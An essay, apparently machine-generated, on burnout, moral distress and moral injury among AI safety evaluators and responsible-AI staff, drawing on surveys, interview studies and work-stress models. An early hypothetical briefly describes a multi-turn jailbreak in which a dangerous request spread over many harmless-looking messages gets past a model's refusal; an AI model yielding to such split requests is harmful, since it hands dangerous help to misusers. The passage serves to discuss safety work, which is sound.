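# Motivation and Moral Burden Among AI Safety Staff

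## What the burden is and who bears it

Companies that build large AI models, and institutes that test them, employ people to find out how the models could do harm and to make that harm less likely. These safety staff often feel answerable for outcomes that depend on rival companies, governments and thousands of strangers. The resulting strain takes several forms, and most of their names come from research on nurses, soldiers and other workers under pressure.

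In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company is testing a new model in the week before its release. On Monday she finds that the model refuses a dangerous request made in a single message, but answers it in about a third of her attempts when she spreads it over a dozen harmless-looking messages. She thinks a fix would take two weeks, but the release is on Thursday. She can report the finding and recommend a delay, but a product executive makes the decision. The executive reads her report, adds some monitoring and keeps the date. She also knows that a rival will release a similarly capable model within the month, probably with a similar weakness, whatever her own company does.

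Her job is evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do and how it behaves. Red-teaming is similar work, in which the tester deliberately attacks the model to find its faults. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitoring that stop dangerous requests or catch the people who make them, and policy staff write the company's rules for release and deal with governments. Responsible-AI staff, often in product companies, work mainly on fairness, ethics and harm to users. Many people do two of these jobs at once. Some of the jobs are much closer to a release than others. An alignment researcher may spend years on a method that no product uses, while the evaluator sees the fault on Monday and the launch on Thursday. None of these jobs by itself gives a person the power to stop a release.

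### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk have often used two categories. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, for instance to make a fake video for a political smear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories are incomplete because they direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a change in one person's behaviour, such as an incautious engineer's or a malicious user's, would reduce the danger. Structural risk comes from the situation that people and companies are all in, so changing any one of them makes little difference. The paper's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but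 on one prominent and still disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and to widen it.

The evaluator's finding involves all three kinds of risk. The model's failure to refuse is an accident risk, a user who exploits it is a misuse risk, and the pressure to release on Thursday is a structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp.

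A race lets each company's caution come to nothing in three steps:

1. Each company expects its rivals to release soon, so a delay could cost it customers and investment.
2. If one company delays alone, many of the customers who wanted the new abilities get them from a rival. The world's exposure to the weakness falls by less than the delaying company's share of the market, and possibly not at all.
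3. Every company's leaders can work this out. Each concludes that waiting alone has a high price and a small benefit, so they all release, including those who would have preferred that everyone wait.

Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the users, and all four models have the weakness. One company withholds its model for two weeks. If all its users move to the other three, the number of people using a model with the weakness stays the same. If half of them wait, the number falls by an eighth.

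So rivals fully cancel the benefit of a delay only if users switch readily and the rivals' models share the fault. If only the evaluator's own model has the fault, a two-week delay prevents real harm whatever the rivals do. She usually can't tell whether a rival's unreleased model shares the fault, because she has no access to it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate competitive pressure with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. We can't infer from one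 crash in another industry how often AI developers make similar trade-offs. But the case seems a reason to use the word "race" with some care, because part of the pressure came from inside Uber, and the chief executive could have eased that part without consulting any rival.

### Burnout

Burnout is probably the most familiar of the terms. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes it as a prolonged response to chronic stressors on the job. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, cynicism and detachment from the work, and a sense of being ineffective and achieving nothing. The standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, grew out of research on caring professions. Its later General Survey replaced coldness towards clients with a broader detachment from work, so it also suits people who work with AI models rather than patients.

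The International Classification of Diseases defines burnout similarly. *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (World Health Organization, 2019) describes it as a "syndrome conceptualized as resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed", with nearly the same three dimensions, and restricts the term to work. The WHO classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. But burnout overlaps with depression, and a person who mistakes depression for burnout may miss the treatment they need.

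A single bad Monday isn't enough to call the evaluator burned out, but burnout would be more likely if this were her fifth launch in a year and she had worked through the weekend before each one. She might wake up tired after a day off, paste old text into new reports because she thinks nobody reads them, and struggle to name anything her work had achieved. She could burn out from the hours alone, without any moral conflict over release decisions.

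### Moral distress

Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, with nurses in mind. Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *Moral distress*, quote his definition of it as knowing the right action when "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to take it. They give the example of a nurse who thinks aggressive treatment is causing a dying patient needless suffering but lacks the authority to resist the physician's order. An AI safety evaluator is in the same position when she has concluded what should be done but a product executive makes the decision. She can feel this distress even if she is well rested.

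Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which principles apply or what the moral problem is, and from moral dilemmas, where clear principles support incompatible actions. An evaluator who can't decide whether a one-in-three failure is serious enough to hold a release is experiencing moral uncertainty rather than moral distress. The distinction had a practical purpose. According to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025), Jameton thought that talk of dilemmas had a softening effect and steered criticism away from the institutions that deserved it.

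Later writers have disagreed about whether the constraint has to be institutional. Brown and Solbakk sorted 58 papers on the question: 25 considered only external constraints, 19 included internal ones such as self-doubt, and 14 took a broader view. They argue that the core of the experience is a felt "I must" conflicting with an "I can't", whatever the source of the "can't", and that some constraints are part of being human and cannot be fixed. They also drop Jameton's requirement that the person "knows" what is right, since a mistaken conviction feels the same as a correct one. The evaluator, too, could be wrong about how serious the weakness is, so her distress, though real, would not show that the release was a mistake.

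Two things stand in her way. The first is that she has no decision rights, meaning the stated power to approve, delay or stop a release. Her company could give her those rights next month. The second is competition from the rival, which no single employer can remove. Governments or an agreement between companies might remove it, so it is hardly a permanent fact of life, but it must look much like one to her.

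It may also be the harder constraint to live with. Brown and Solbakk imagine the nurse telling colleagues that she at least has someone to blame, and suggest that blame can ease distress by giving it an outlet. Structural risk tends to leave people with no one to blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The idea that safety staff suffer more from a constraint when no one is to blame for it is a guess, but surveys could test it.

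### Moral injury

The concept of moral injury comes from work with combat veterans and has two main definitions. Shay (2014), in *Moral Injury*, drew on 20 years as a psychiatrist to Vietnam veterans and defined it as a betrayal of what's right by someone who holds legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, defined it as the lasting impact of perpetrating, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. For Shay, the main difference is who does the violating, a powerholder in his definition and the self in theirs. He thinks either can lead to the other, as when a Marine obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind.

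The evaluator's case does not clearly meet either definition. An executive who openly overrules her recommendation, within his authority, has made a decision she thinks is wrong, which falls short of betrayal. If the company had promised the public never to release a model with a known weakness of this kind, and the executive had hidden her report, the case would come close to Shay's definition. Litz and colleagues' definition could apply if she had softened the report herself to avoid conflict and someone had used the weakness months later to hurt people, even though many others contributed to the outcome. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands.

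Litz and colleagues also explain why the harm lasts. People who attribute the act to one exceptional situation have a good chance of coming to terms with it, but those who take it as proof of a permanent flaw in their character feel shame and withdraw from the people who might have changed their minds. Guilt over a specific act does less damage and often leads to amends. Therapists should not assume that the self-blame is distorted, because it may be accurate, as in the second version of the story, where the evaluator did soften the report.

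It is unclear how far this applies to office work. Litz and colleagues relied largely on studies of killing and atrocity, and in 2009 they wrote that researchers had yet to examine the separate effect of failing to prevent an atrocity or learning about one, which are the parts of the idea closest to safety work. The term has since broadened. Most of the experts in the focus groups behind *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* (2026) objected to the high-stakes condition, and some stressed slow, systemic causes. VanderWeele and colleagues go further and define moral injury as moral distress that persists, with no wrongdoing required. By that standard, an evaluator whose distress over the release lasts into the following spring could have a moral injury. The older, narrower usage seems more helpful for safety staff because it separates people who could not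 act from people who believe that they or their leaders did wrong, and the two groups need different help.

### Self-efficacy and collective efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura described two kinds of belief that can ease or worsen any of these strains. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that their own actions can bring about a given result. Collective efficacy is a group's shared belief that it can do so by acting together. In *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy*, Bandura (2000) points out that people can reach many of the outcomes they seek only through interdependent efforts. According to the article's abstract, people have little incentive to act unless they believe that they can produce the effects they want and prevent the ones they don't.

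Because self-efficacy is a belief about a particular result, the evaluator can have high self-efficacy for one result and low self-efficacy for another. She is sure that she can find weaknesses in a model but doubts that her reports can change a release date. She has almost no faith that she can slow the industry down on her own, and she is surely right about that. Burnout's sense of ineffectiveness, by contrast, can affect how she sees the whole job, including the parts she does well.

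Collective efficacy is the belief among her and her colleagues, at her company and perhaps at the rival, that together they could get releases held for a fault like this one. In a race this belief probably matters more than her private confidence, since the third step above fails only when several companies wait together. A confident group can still be mistaken. Its results also depend on how well people coordinate and who leads them, so a team of capable people may achieve very little.

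### Why the difference matters for action

Suppose the evaluator tells her manager that she is burnt out, and he gives her two weeks off. That is a sensible start if she is exhausted, because chronic overload leaves people little opportunity to rest and recover, as Maslach and Leiter note. But if the trouble is moral distress, she comes back rested to the same executive and the same release date, which she is still no more able to delay. Her manager may also believe that he has dealt with the problem. Jameton's complaint about the word "dilemma" also applies to "burnout" when people use it to describe a fault in how a company makes decisions as one employee's tiredness.

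The opposite mistake is also possible. A formal right to delay releases would address her lack of authority, but it would not shorten a seventy-hour week or slow the rival. Someone who softened a report and can't forgive herself needs a different kind of help. For veterans, Litz and colleagues propose telling a trusted person what happened, working through what it means and making amends.

In practice these states overlap. Maslach and Leiter link burnout to overload, lack of control, and conflict between a person's values and the employer's, though they caution that most of the research is correlational. An evaluator with no say over releases might therefore burn out even on reasonable hours, so the word she uses for her trouble is a poor guide to the remedy. Her manager would learn more by asking what would have to be different at the next launch. She might want more sleep, a say in the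 launch date, never to sign another report she has watered down, or some sign that the other company would wait too.

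## Finding out how common the strain is

It is hard to find out how many safety staff at AI developers are under this strain, because nobody seems to have published separate rates of burnout, moral distress and moral injury for them. The closest substitutes are a 2026 survey of people who work on large global problems, some newspaper reporting about sick leave, and a good deal of research on doctoral students, who resemble safety staff in some ways.

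### A survey of about 80 people

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, described his team's survey on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on problems such as pandemics and AI. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway. Rodriguez, who hosted the June 2026 episode, puts the total at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

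The team gave people a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they had. The median respondent picked six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. Loneliness (32%) and hopelessness or depression (29%) were less common. Of the respondents, 52% said these difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

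Yet very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg sees no contradiction, because a person can struggle a lot without the pattern of symptoms that defines either disorder. Most of these people were still working but found it hard to stop. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives".

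The burnout figure is less precise than it looks. Greenberg said that "burnout" can mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function, whereas Maslach and Leiter define it by three specific dimensions. He also gave no rate for moral distress or moral injury. A well-rested evaluator in moral distress because her executive had overruled her might have ticked "guilt", "anxiety" or nothing.

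### Sampling error and selection bias

With only 80 respondents, chance alone could make these percentages quite inaccurate. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For burnout, p is 0.59 and n is about 80, so the margin is roughly 11 percentage points and the range is 48% to 70%. If only 60 people answered the question, the range widens to about 47% to 71%.

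The formula assumes that everyone in the field was equally likely to answer, and they almost certainly weren't. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open post on the Effective Altruism Forum and said there that the survey was about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. People without such challenges had little reason to spend five to fifteen minutes on it. Exhausted people might also have ignored the request, which would bias the result in the other direction.

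The table below shows the size of this effect for several assumed differences in willingness to answer. Each row gives the true burnout rate that would produce 59% in the survey.

| Willingness of burnt-out people to answer, compared with everyone else | True rate that would show up as 59% |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 32% |
| Twice as likely | 42% |
| Equally likely | 59% |
| Half as likely | 74% |

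More responses wouldn't fix this bias. If burnt-out people are three times as likely to answer, then 8,000 answers collected the same way would give a very precise estimate of 59% when the true figure was 32%. The only remedies are to find out who didn't answer, or to recruit in a way that gives people less choice about whether to answer.

The recruitment post also invited people who worked on climate change, animal welfare, global health and nuclear safety, and Greenberg's headline figures combine them with people who worked on AI. Someone who works on factory farming is thinking about suffering that is happening now, and a researcher at a small charity does not work to release deadlines, so the rates for safety staff at AI companies could be higher or lower. One strength of the survey is that the post invited people who had left the work, whom a survey of current staff would miss.

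A larger survey of effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps heavily with AI safety, gives a more cheerful picture. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to this 2022 survey said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. The post notes that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented. The question was also different, since someone can lose sleep over their work and still think their life is better for having it. *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, an earlier analysis of 303 effective altruists, warns against taking its point estimates at face value, and the same caution seems right for Greenberg's.

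Burnout and trouble switching off are probably not rare among people who do this work, but the survey can't show whether burnout affects a third of them or three quarters.

### Sick leave and distress in the Financial Times

Sick leave is a different kind of evidence from a survey answer, because the person has had to stop working. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times published "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's account of the article, several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that independently tests advanced models, had taken sick leave for stress and were receiving counselling. The newspaper's sources blamed the tight timetable for testing models before release, as well as worry about how quickly the technology was spreading and improving.

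Employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar concerns. One DeepMind employee felt that making AI safer was an impossible job, and recalled that Google staff had objected in April to the use of the company's models in classified work for the US Department of Defense. This employee said colleagues were resigning or taking mental health leave, partly because they felt they were losing control and partly because they felt they were building something harmful. The first feeling resembles moral distress, and the second is closer to moral injury.

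The article shows that serious cases exist at important institutions, which an anonymous survey across many causes could not do, but it doesn't show how common they are. "Several" people would be an emergency in an office of thirty but might be normal in a busy office of three hundred, and a fair judgement would need the sick-leave rate at comparable public bodies. People who talk to a reporter about stress have also selected themselves, much as the survey's respondents did. The newspaper counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had left the three companies in two years after raising safety concerns, but they may have resigned over disagreements rather than ill health.

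### High stakes or ordinary working conditions

The institute's staff complained about the timetable and the technology, and people in the field disagree about which kind of complaint matters more.

Some people think the stakes make AI safety work unusually hard to bear. Someone who believes their work affects whether humanity survives always has a reason to work another hour, and going home at six can feel like a moral decision. Therapists who spoke to Rodriguez described clients in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. Greenberg also expects especially high rates of worry among people who feel morally responsible for helping with problems that seem huge and fast-changing.

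Others suspect that this explanation is popular partly because it is more flattering to be exhausted by responsibility for the world's fate than by a team with poor boundaries where everyone competes to look dedicated. On this view, AI safety has the same problems as other high-pressure workplaces, including long hours, short contracts and perfectionism. Early-career academics have much the same troubles, even when their work has nothing to do with extinction. Rodriguez admitted on the podcast that she wants to work harder partly because she wants people to admire her.

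A chatbot compiled the figures that people have used to compare Greenberg's respondents with academics, so they need checking against the research. They hold up unevenly:

- **Hours.** The chatbot's comparison gave 49% of PhD students as reporting a long-hours culture at their university. In a later graduate survey, Nature also found nearly half, with 70% spending more than 40 hours a week on their programme. The number is sound, but a long-hours culture at a university is not the same thing as being personally unable to switch off.
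- **Imposter feelings.** The comparison set 42% of doctoral students against the survey's 60%. Other studies give higher figures. *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students*, a review, cites 50.6% of PhD students at Ghent University, who judged for themselves that they had the problem. It also cites 56% of 130 Romanian psychology graduate students, who scored above 60 out of 100 on a standard 20-item scale. With a margin of error of about 11 points on the survey's figure, either number removes any clear difference.
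- **Thoughts of leaving.** In a survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to work. That is close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey, although his figure includes people who had only thought about cutting back.

The comparison goes most wrong on depression and anxiety. The usual figures for PhD students, 24% with clinically significant depression and 17% with clinically significant anxiety, come from the studies pooled in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021). The 24% is the share of people whose symptoms passed a threshold on a questionnaire. The chatbot treated it as equivalent to the 29% of Greenberg's respondents who reported hopelessness or depression by picking an item from a list.

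It is fairer to compare the doctoral students with Greenberg's other finding, that very few of his respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder. By that comparison, the doctoral students look worse off. The comparison is rough, because he gave no percentage and different questionnaires have different thresholds. The academic rates also vary enormously. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* reports that 57% of participants passed the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression and 34% passed the one for anxiety. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the view that AI safety does exceptional psychological damage.

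People who attribute the strain to the stakes of the work have a reasonable reply. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and very little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If safety staff have the same troubles without the same causes, something else must be causing them, and the stakes are the obvious candidate.

Whether this works depends on how secure jobs in AI safety are. They are often insecure for people trying to enter the field. One estimate put AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time positions in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many of those fellowships last only a few months, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but temporary work is a large part of the field. MATS, a well-known training programme, followed up 18 of its researchers five months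 after their extended fellowships ended. Three had jobs at established organisations, three were unemployed, and most of the rest were doing independent research or PhDs. People entering the field are in much the same position as postdocs, though their contracts can be shorter.

Short contracts can't explain the strain on evaluators with permanent, well-paid jobs at large AI companies, so the argument from stakes is stronger for them. Nobody has published rates of strain for this group.

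Long hours could still explain it. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* links both depression and anxiety with longer working hours, imposter thoughts, perfectionism and loneliness, all of which a permanent employee can have. These are correlations, and depression could make people lonelier or slow their work so that they need longer hours to finish it.

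The two explanations may be parts of the same process. According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the Financial Times article, a former employee of the institute thought that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. If that is right, the belief causes some of the strain through bad management, which an employer could fix without changing anyone's mind about the risk.

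Rodriguez also notes that some survey respondents felt less anxious once they began concrete work on the problem. This suggests that their anxiety came partly from feeling helpless. If it came only from knowing about the danger, working on the problem should have made it worse.

I suspect that ordinary conditions explain most of the trouble switching off and the imposter feelings, and that the stakes matter more for guilt.

 

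A proper test would compare people with the same hours and type of contract to see whether those who feel more responsible and have less control are under more strain. Interviews with responsible-AI staff can suggest what to look for, but they don't show how common the strain is.

If the causes of the strain are mostly ordinary, employers can start with remedies that other workplaces have already tried, without waiting for something designed for AI safety. But universities have known about their own problem for decades and haven't solved it.

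### How much work the strain costs

One estimate is that mental health problems reduce AI safety's total output by 6 to 7%, with an 80% confidence interval from about 3 to 13%. A language model produced the estimate, and the person who published it had only skimmed the working. Nobody measured anyone's output, so the interval isn't a margin of error in the sense used above.

In Greenberg's survey, 52% of people reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. If everyone else lost nothing, the estimated overall loss of 6.5% would mean that each affected person lost 12.5%, or five hours of a forty-hour week. That is plausible, but so are higher and lower figures. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group therapy programmes for effective altruists, has written that unmet mental health needs could reduce productivity by up to 35%. If each affected person lost that much, the overall loss would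 be about 18%. If only 30% of people were affected and each lost 12.5%, it would be under 4%.

Rethink Wellbeing also says that participants in its programme reported gains equivalent to about eight extra working hours a week. These gains are self-reported by people who chose to join, and without a control group there is no way to know how many would have improved anyway.

Another difficulty is choosing what to compare the present with. The belief that the work matters enormously causes some of the strain, but it also brings people into the field and makes them work hard, so a calmer workforce might not produce 6% more. Every workforce also loses some output to poor mental health. Employers don't need the figure, since staff who are suffering deserve help whether or not it raises output.

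### How an employer could measure it

An AI company surveying its own safety staff has a big advantage over an open survey because it knows exactly who works there. Suppose it has 40 safety staff, 36 of them answer, and 18 of those meet its definition of burnout. The true rate must then be between 45% (if none of the four who didn't answer are burnt out) and 55% (if all four are), however burnout affects people's willingness to answer.

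To measure burnout, the company could use the General Survey version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, in which people rate how often they have particular feelings about their work. The company should keep the scores for the three dimensions separate, because an exhausted team that still believes in its work needs different help from a rested team that has stopped caring.

Moral distress needs its own scale, and the existing ones are mostly for hospitals. The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals lists difficult situations, has respondents rate how often each one happens and how distressing it is, and multiplies the two ratings. A version for safety staff could keep this method and replace the situations. The new ones might include a release going ahead before testing had finished, someone overruling a recommendation without giving a reason, and the respondent softening a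 finding to avoid conflict. The company would first have to try the questions on a few people and check that the answers don't just measure tiredness.

The scores would mean little without a comparison group. A good one would be product engineers at the same company who have similar hours and deadlines but no responsibility for safety. If they are equally burnt out, the hours are a more likely cause than the stakes. If both groups are equally exhausted but safety staff have much higher moral distress, a lighter workload probably won't be enough. Asking the same questions at several companies would help even more, because safety staff and product engineers at one company work under the same management.

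A single survey can also mislead. One taken in launch week will find more exhaustion than one taken a month later, and neither shows whether people recover. The company could survey staff every three months and again soon after each major release. The average may improve just because the worst-affected people have left, so the company should also count how many people resign or go on sick leave between surveys.

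Anonymity is hard to protect in small teams, even without names. Suppose a company publishes a team of twelve's average exhaustion score, which is 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 6. It then publishes an average of 2.8 for eleven of them, leaving out the one person who has moved to another project. The twelve scores add up to 36 and the eleven to 30.8, so anyone who knows who moved can work out that her score was 5.2. Reporting only on groups of at least ten, a common kind of rule, would not have protected her.

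An outside organisation should therefore hold the individual answers, link them from one round to the next with a code that the employer never sees, and refuse to publish results for overlapping groups that allow this kind of subtraction. A manager with four staff will then get no figures for her own team. She will have to talk to them instead, which will only work if they trust her enough to answer.

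## Finding what in the job causes it

A manager deciding what to ask her staff about strain can start with two general models of work stress. Interviews with responsible-AI staff have also identified causes that these models describe poorly or leave out.

### Demands and control

In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed that job strain depends mainly on demands and control. Demands are the workload and the pressures that come with it, such as deadlines, unexpected tasks and conflicting instructions. Control is how much say a person has over the work. *Moderated Role of Social Support in the Relationship between Job Strain, Burnout, and Organizational Commitment*, a study of operating-room nurses, divides control into skill discretion (room to learn and try new methods) and decision authority (freedom to make decisions about one's work and some influence over policy).

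The damage builds up slowly. *Why Are Workplace Social Support Programs Not Improving the Mental Health of Canadian Correctional Officers?* describes a model in which people use up mental resources to meet rising demands while their bodies stay in a state of raised arousal. If the demands stay high for long enough, the resources run out and health suffers. Someone with control over the work can change its order, pace or method before that happens.

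Karasek expected the most harm from "high-strain" jobs, which combine heavy demands with little control. The evaluator's launch week fits that description. "Active" jobs have heavy demands and a lot of control, like leading a research group that picks its own problems. Low-strain jobs have light demands and plenty of control. Passive jobs have light demands and little control, like running the same short scripted test on every new model.

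The model has a gap for safety staff because it defines control as control over one's own work. An alignment researcher who chooses her problems, methods and hours has an active job by Karasek's definition, and she would score high for control on a questionnaire based on the model. She may still believe that the whole field will fail and that nothing she does at work will change how fast rival companies move.

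### Does control soften the effect of demands?

Researchers generally agree that heavy demands and low control each go with worse health. The dispute is over the buffer hypothesis, which says that control also makes the demands themselves less harmful. A formula shows the difference:

exhaustion = a + b × demands − c × control − d × (demands × control)

Here a is the starting level, b is the harm from demands and c is the relief from control. If control buffers demands, d is above zero. Otherwise d is zero and the two effects add up.

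On an invented scale, an evaluator with ordinary hours and no say over her work scores 30. Working ten extra hours a week adds 12 points, and having a say subtracts 8. If d is zero, an evaluator with both the extra hours and the say scores 34, and the extra hours still add the full 12 points. If d is 7, she scores 27, and the extra hours add only 5. In the second case, a company could protect her quite well by giving her more control without cutting her hours.

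There is some evidence that control buffers the effects of job stressors. PsyPost (2020) reported on a study by Erik Gonzalez-Mulé that linked stressors to declining mental health and death more strongly among workers with less control. He called the results for physical health mixed and inconclusive. His measure also did not separate "good" stressors from "bad" ones, so a hard technical problem and a pointless approval form both counted as demands, though control might help much more with one than the other.

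Most of the evidence is against the idea that job control reduces the harm from job demands. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands, Resources, and Stress*, pooled 77 samples with more than 141,000 participants and, like earlier reviewers, mostly failed to find this interaction. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that it is absent, so Huth and Chung-Yan (2023), in *Quantifying the Evidence for the Absence of the Job Demands and Job Control Interaction*, used Bayesian methods, which can weigh evidence for absence. They found strong evidence that control does not reduce the harm from demands. Karasek himself seems to have cared less about the interaction than his successors did. According to *A Person-Centered Approach to the Job Demands–Control Model*, he wrote in 1989 that it was not the model's primary issue.

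Huth and Chung-Yan stress that demands and control each matter on their own, so the evaluator would benefit from having a say over her work even if d is zero. But some research suggests that the benefit of autonomy levels off in complex jobs, and most safety jobs are complex.

Daniels and colleagues cite reviews in which job characteristics predicted later changes in well-being, even after researchers adjusted for personality. So the link can't be explained entirely by unhappy people describing their jobs more gloomily, which would make it of little use to a manager. Daniels and colleagues also report mixed results from attempts to redesign jobs, so a manager who has found a cause may still have trouble removing it.

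### Demands and resources

In 2001 Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues published a broader successor, the job demands-resources model. They kept the idea of demands but treated control as one resource among many. A resource is anything in the job that helps people reach their goals, reduces the strain of the demands or helps them develop, such as feedback, recognition, support from colleagues or job security.

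In the model, high demands and missing resources lead to different parts of burnout. High demands require sustained effort, which leads to exhaustion if people don't recover enough. Missing resources make goals harder to reach, so people protect themselves by caring less and become detached from their work. An evaluator who works normal hours but never hears what became of his reports may therefore stop believing they matter, even if he isn't exhausted.

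Demerouti's version suits safety staff better than Karasek's because it includes feedback and recognition. But almost anything pleasant about a job can count as a resource, which makes the model hard to prove wrong. It is perhaps more useful as a checklist than as a theory, and someone still has to find out which items a given job lacks.

### Answerable without authority

Responsible-AI staff were describing burnout publicly by 2022. In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä (2022) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began having regular breakdowns after two years at the company. She realized she was burnt out only after speaking to a therapist, and she took medical leave. Rumman Chowdhury, who directed a similar team at Twitter, said that she too had "burned out really hard at one point" (IAPP, *Burnout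 high among responsible AI teams*, 2022). Some companies already offered these teams extra pay and mental health support, but staff still described the work as exhausting.

Interview studies describe the jobs behind such stories in more detail. None measured burnout against a comparison group, so they can suggest causes but can't show which does the most damage.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. One applied scientist had joined a high-priority launch to help reduce its risks, but was told that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found. This company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a manager can't infer much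 about who can stop a launch from the existence of a procedure.

Participants generally had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely interferes with a product team's work, while a fix can delay or worsen a feature. For example, nobody minded when the evaluator found a weakness, but fixing it would have delayed the launch.

Lack of authority doesn't trouble everyone, though. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought their job was to give product managers accurate information, and that the managers should make the final trade-off. Some may have taken this view as a way of accepting a situation they couldn't change. Still, it suggests that the strain comes from a mismatch between responsibility and authority. A person who is supposed to inform a decision, and thinks that is right, has less reason to feel answerable for the result than someone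 whose employer calls her responsible for safety and then overrules her.

### The work of persuading people

People who can't require a change have to talk others into it. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, studied this work through interviews with 22 people in the United States and Canada who considered themselves advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the authors, and most of the rest worked at similar companies. The interviews lasted 54 minutes on average. From the transcripts the authors identified five recurring challenges and fourteen ways of dealing with them:

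| Challenge | What advocates did |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | Spoke up when a relevant topic arose; used real examples, including embarrassing ones; built an audience and adapted to it |
| Colleagues can't see how it applies to their product | Showed its business value; pointed to existing policies; linked it to values the team already held, such as privacy |
| Colleagues see advocates as obstacles | Struck a tone of partnership; stressed shared goals; avoided the term "responsible AI"; talked through future scenarios |
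| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Gathered views from people with different expertise; wrote short, concrete documents |
| Nobody is sure what to do about a problem | Settled for small gains; drew on personal networks |

Each of these takes time and tact, and none of the participants had formal training in negotiation. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six did formal work on it as volunteers, such as training product teams, and the other eight raised issues as they came up in their ordinary jobs. One participant said it hurt their self-esteem to prepare plans, argue for them and have requests for resources refused "over and over". Another complained that leaders claimed to love responsible AI but left it out of the company's goals and gave people little recognition for it.

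In Demerouti's terms, this work adds a demand and lacks a resource, so the model would predict both exhaustion and detachment. Some participants did pull back, and one decided to spend most of their limited time with colleagues who already cared. The interviewers had asked how people kept up their energy when they felt drained, so the participants' explanations for their exhaustion are more informative than the fact that they mentioned it.

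Freedom to shape the job seems to help people in official roles, as Karasek would expect. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found that most of their 15 interviewees with formal responsible-AI roles had benefited from being able to shape those roles themselves. But people who define their own jobs may never set limits on them.

### Success that nobody can see

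When safety work succeeds, nobody sees the harm it prevented, so the person who did the work has little to show at a performance review or a budget meeting. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this made keeping teams funded a continual struggle. Product managers could promise to raise a target figure by the end of the quarter, while the ethics team could only point to harm that might have occurred.

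Demands for proof can make the problem worse. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes James, a doctoral student who interned at a large company that made its money from users' attention. His team wanted to make some features safer by slowing them down, but first they had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them. James never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

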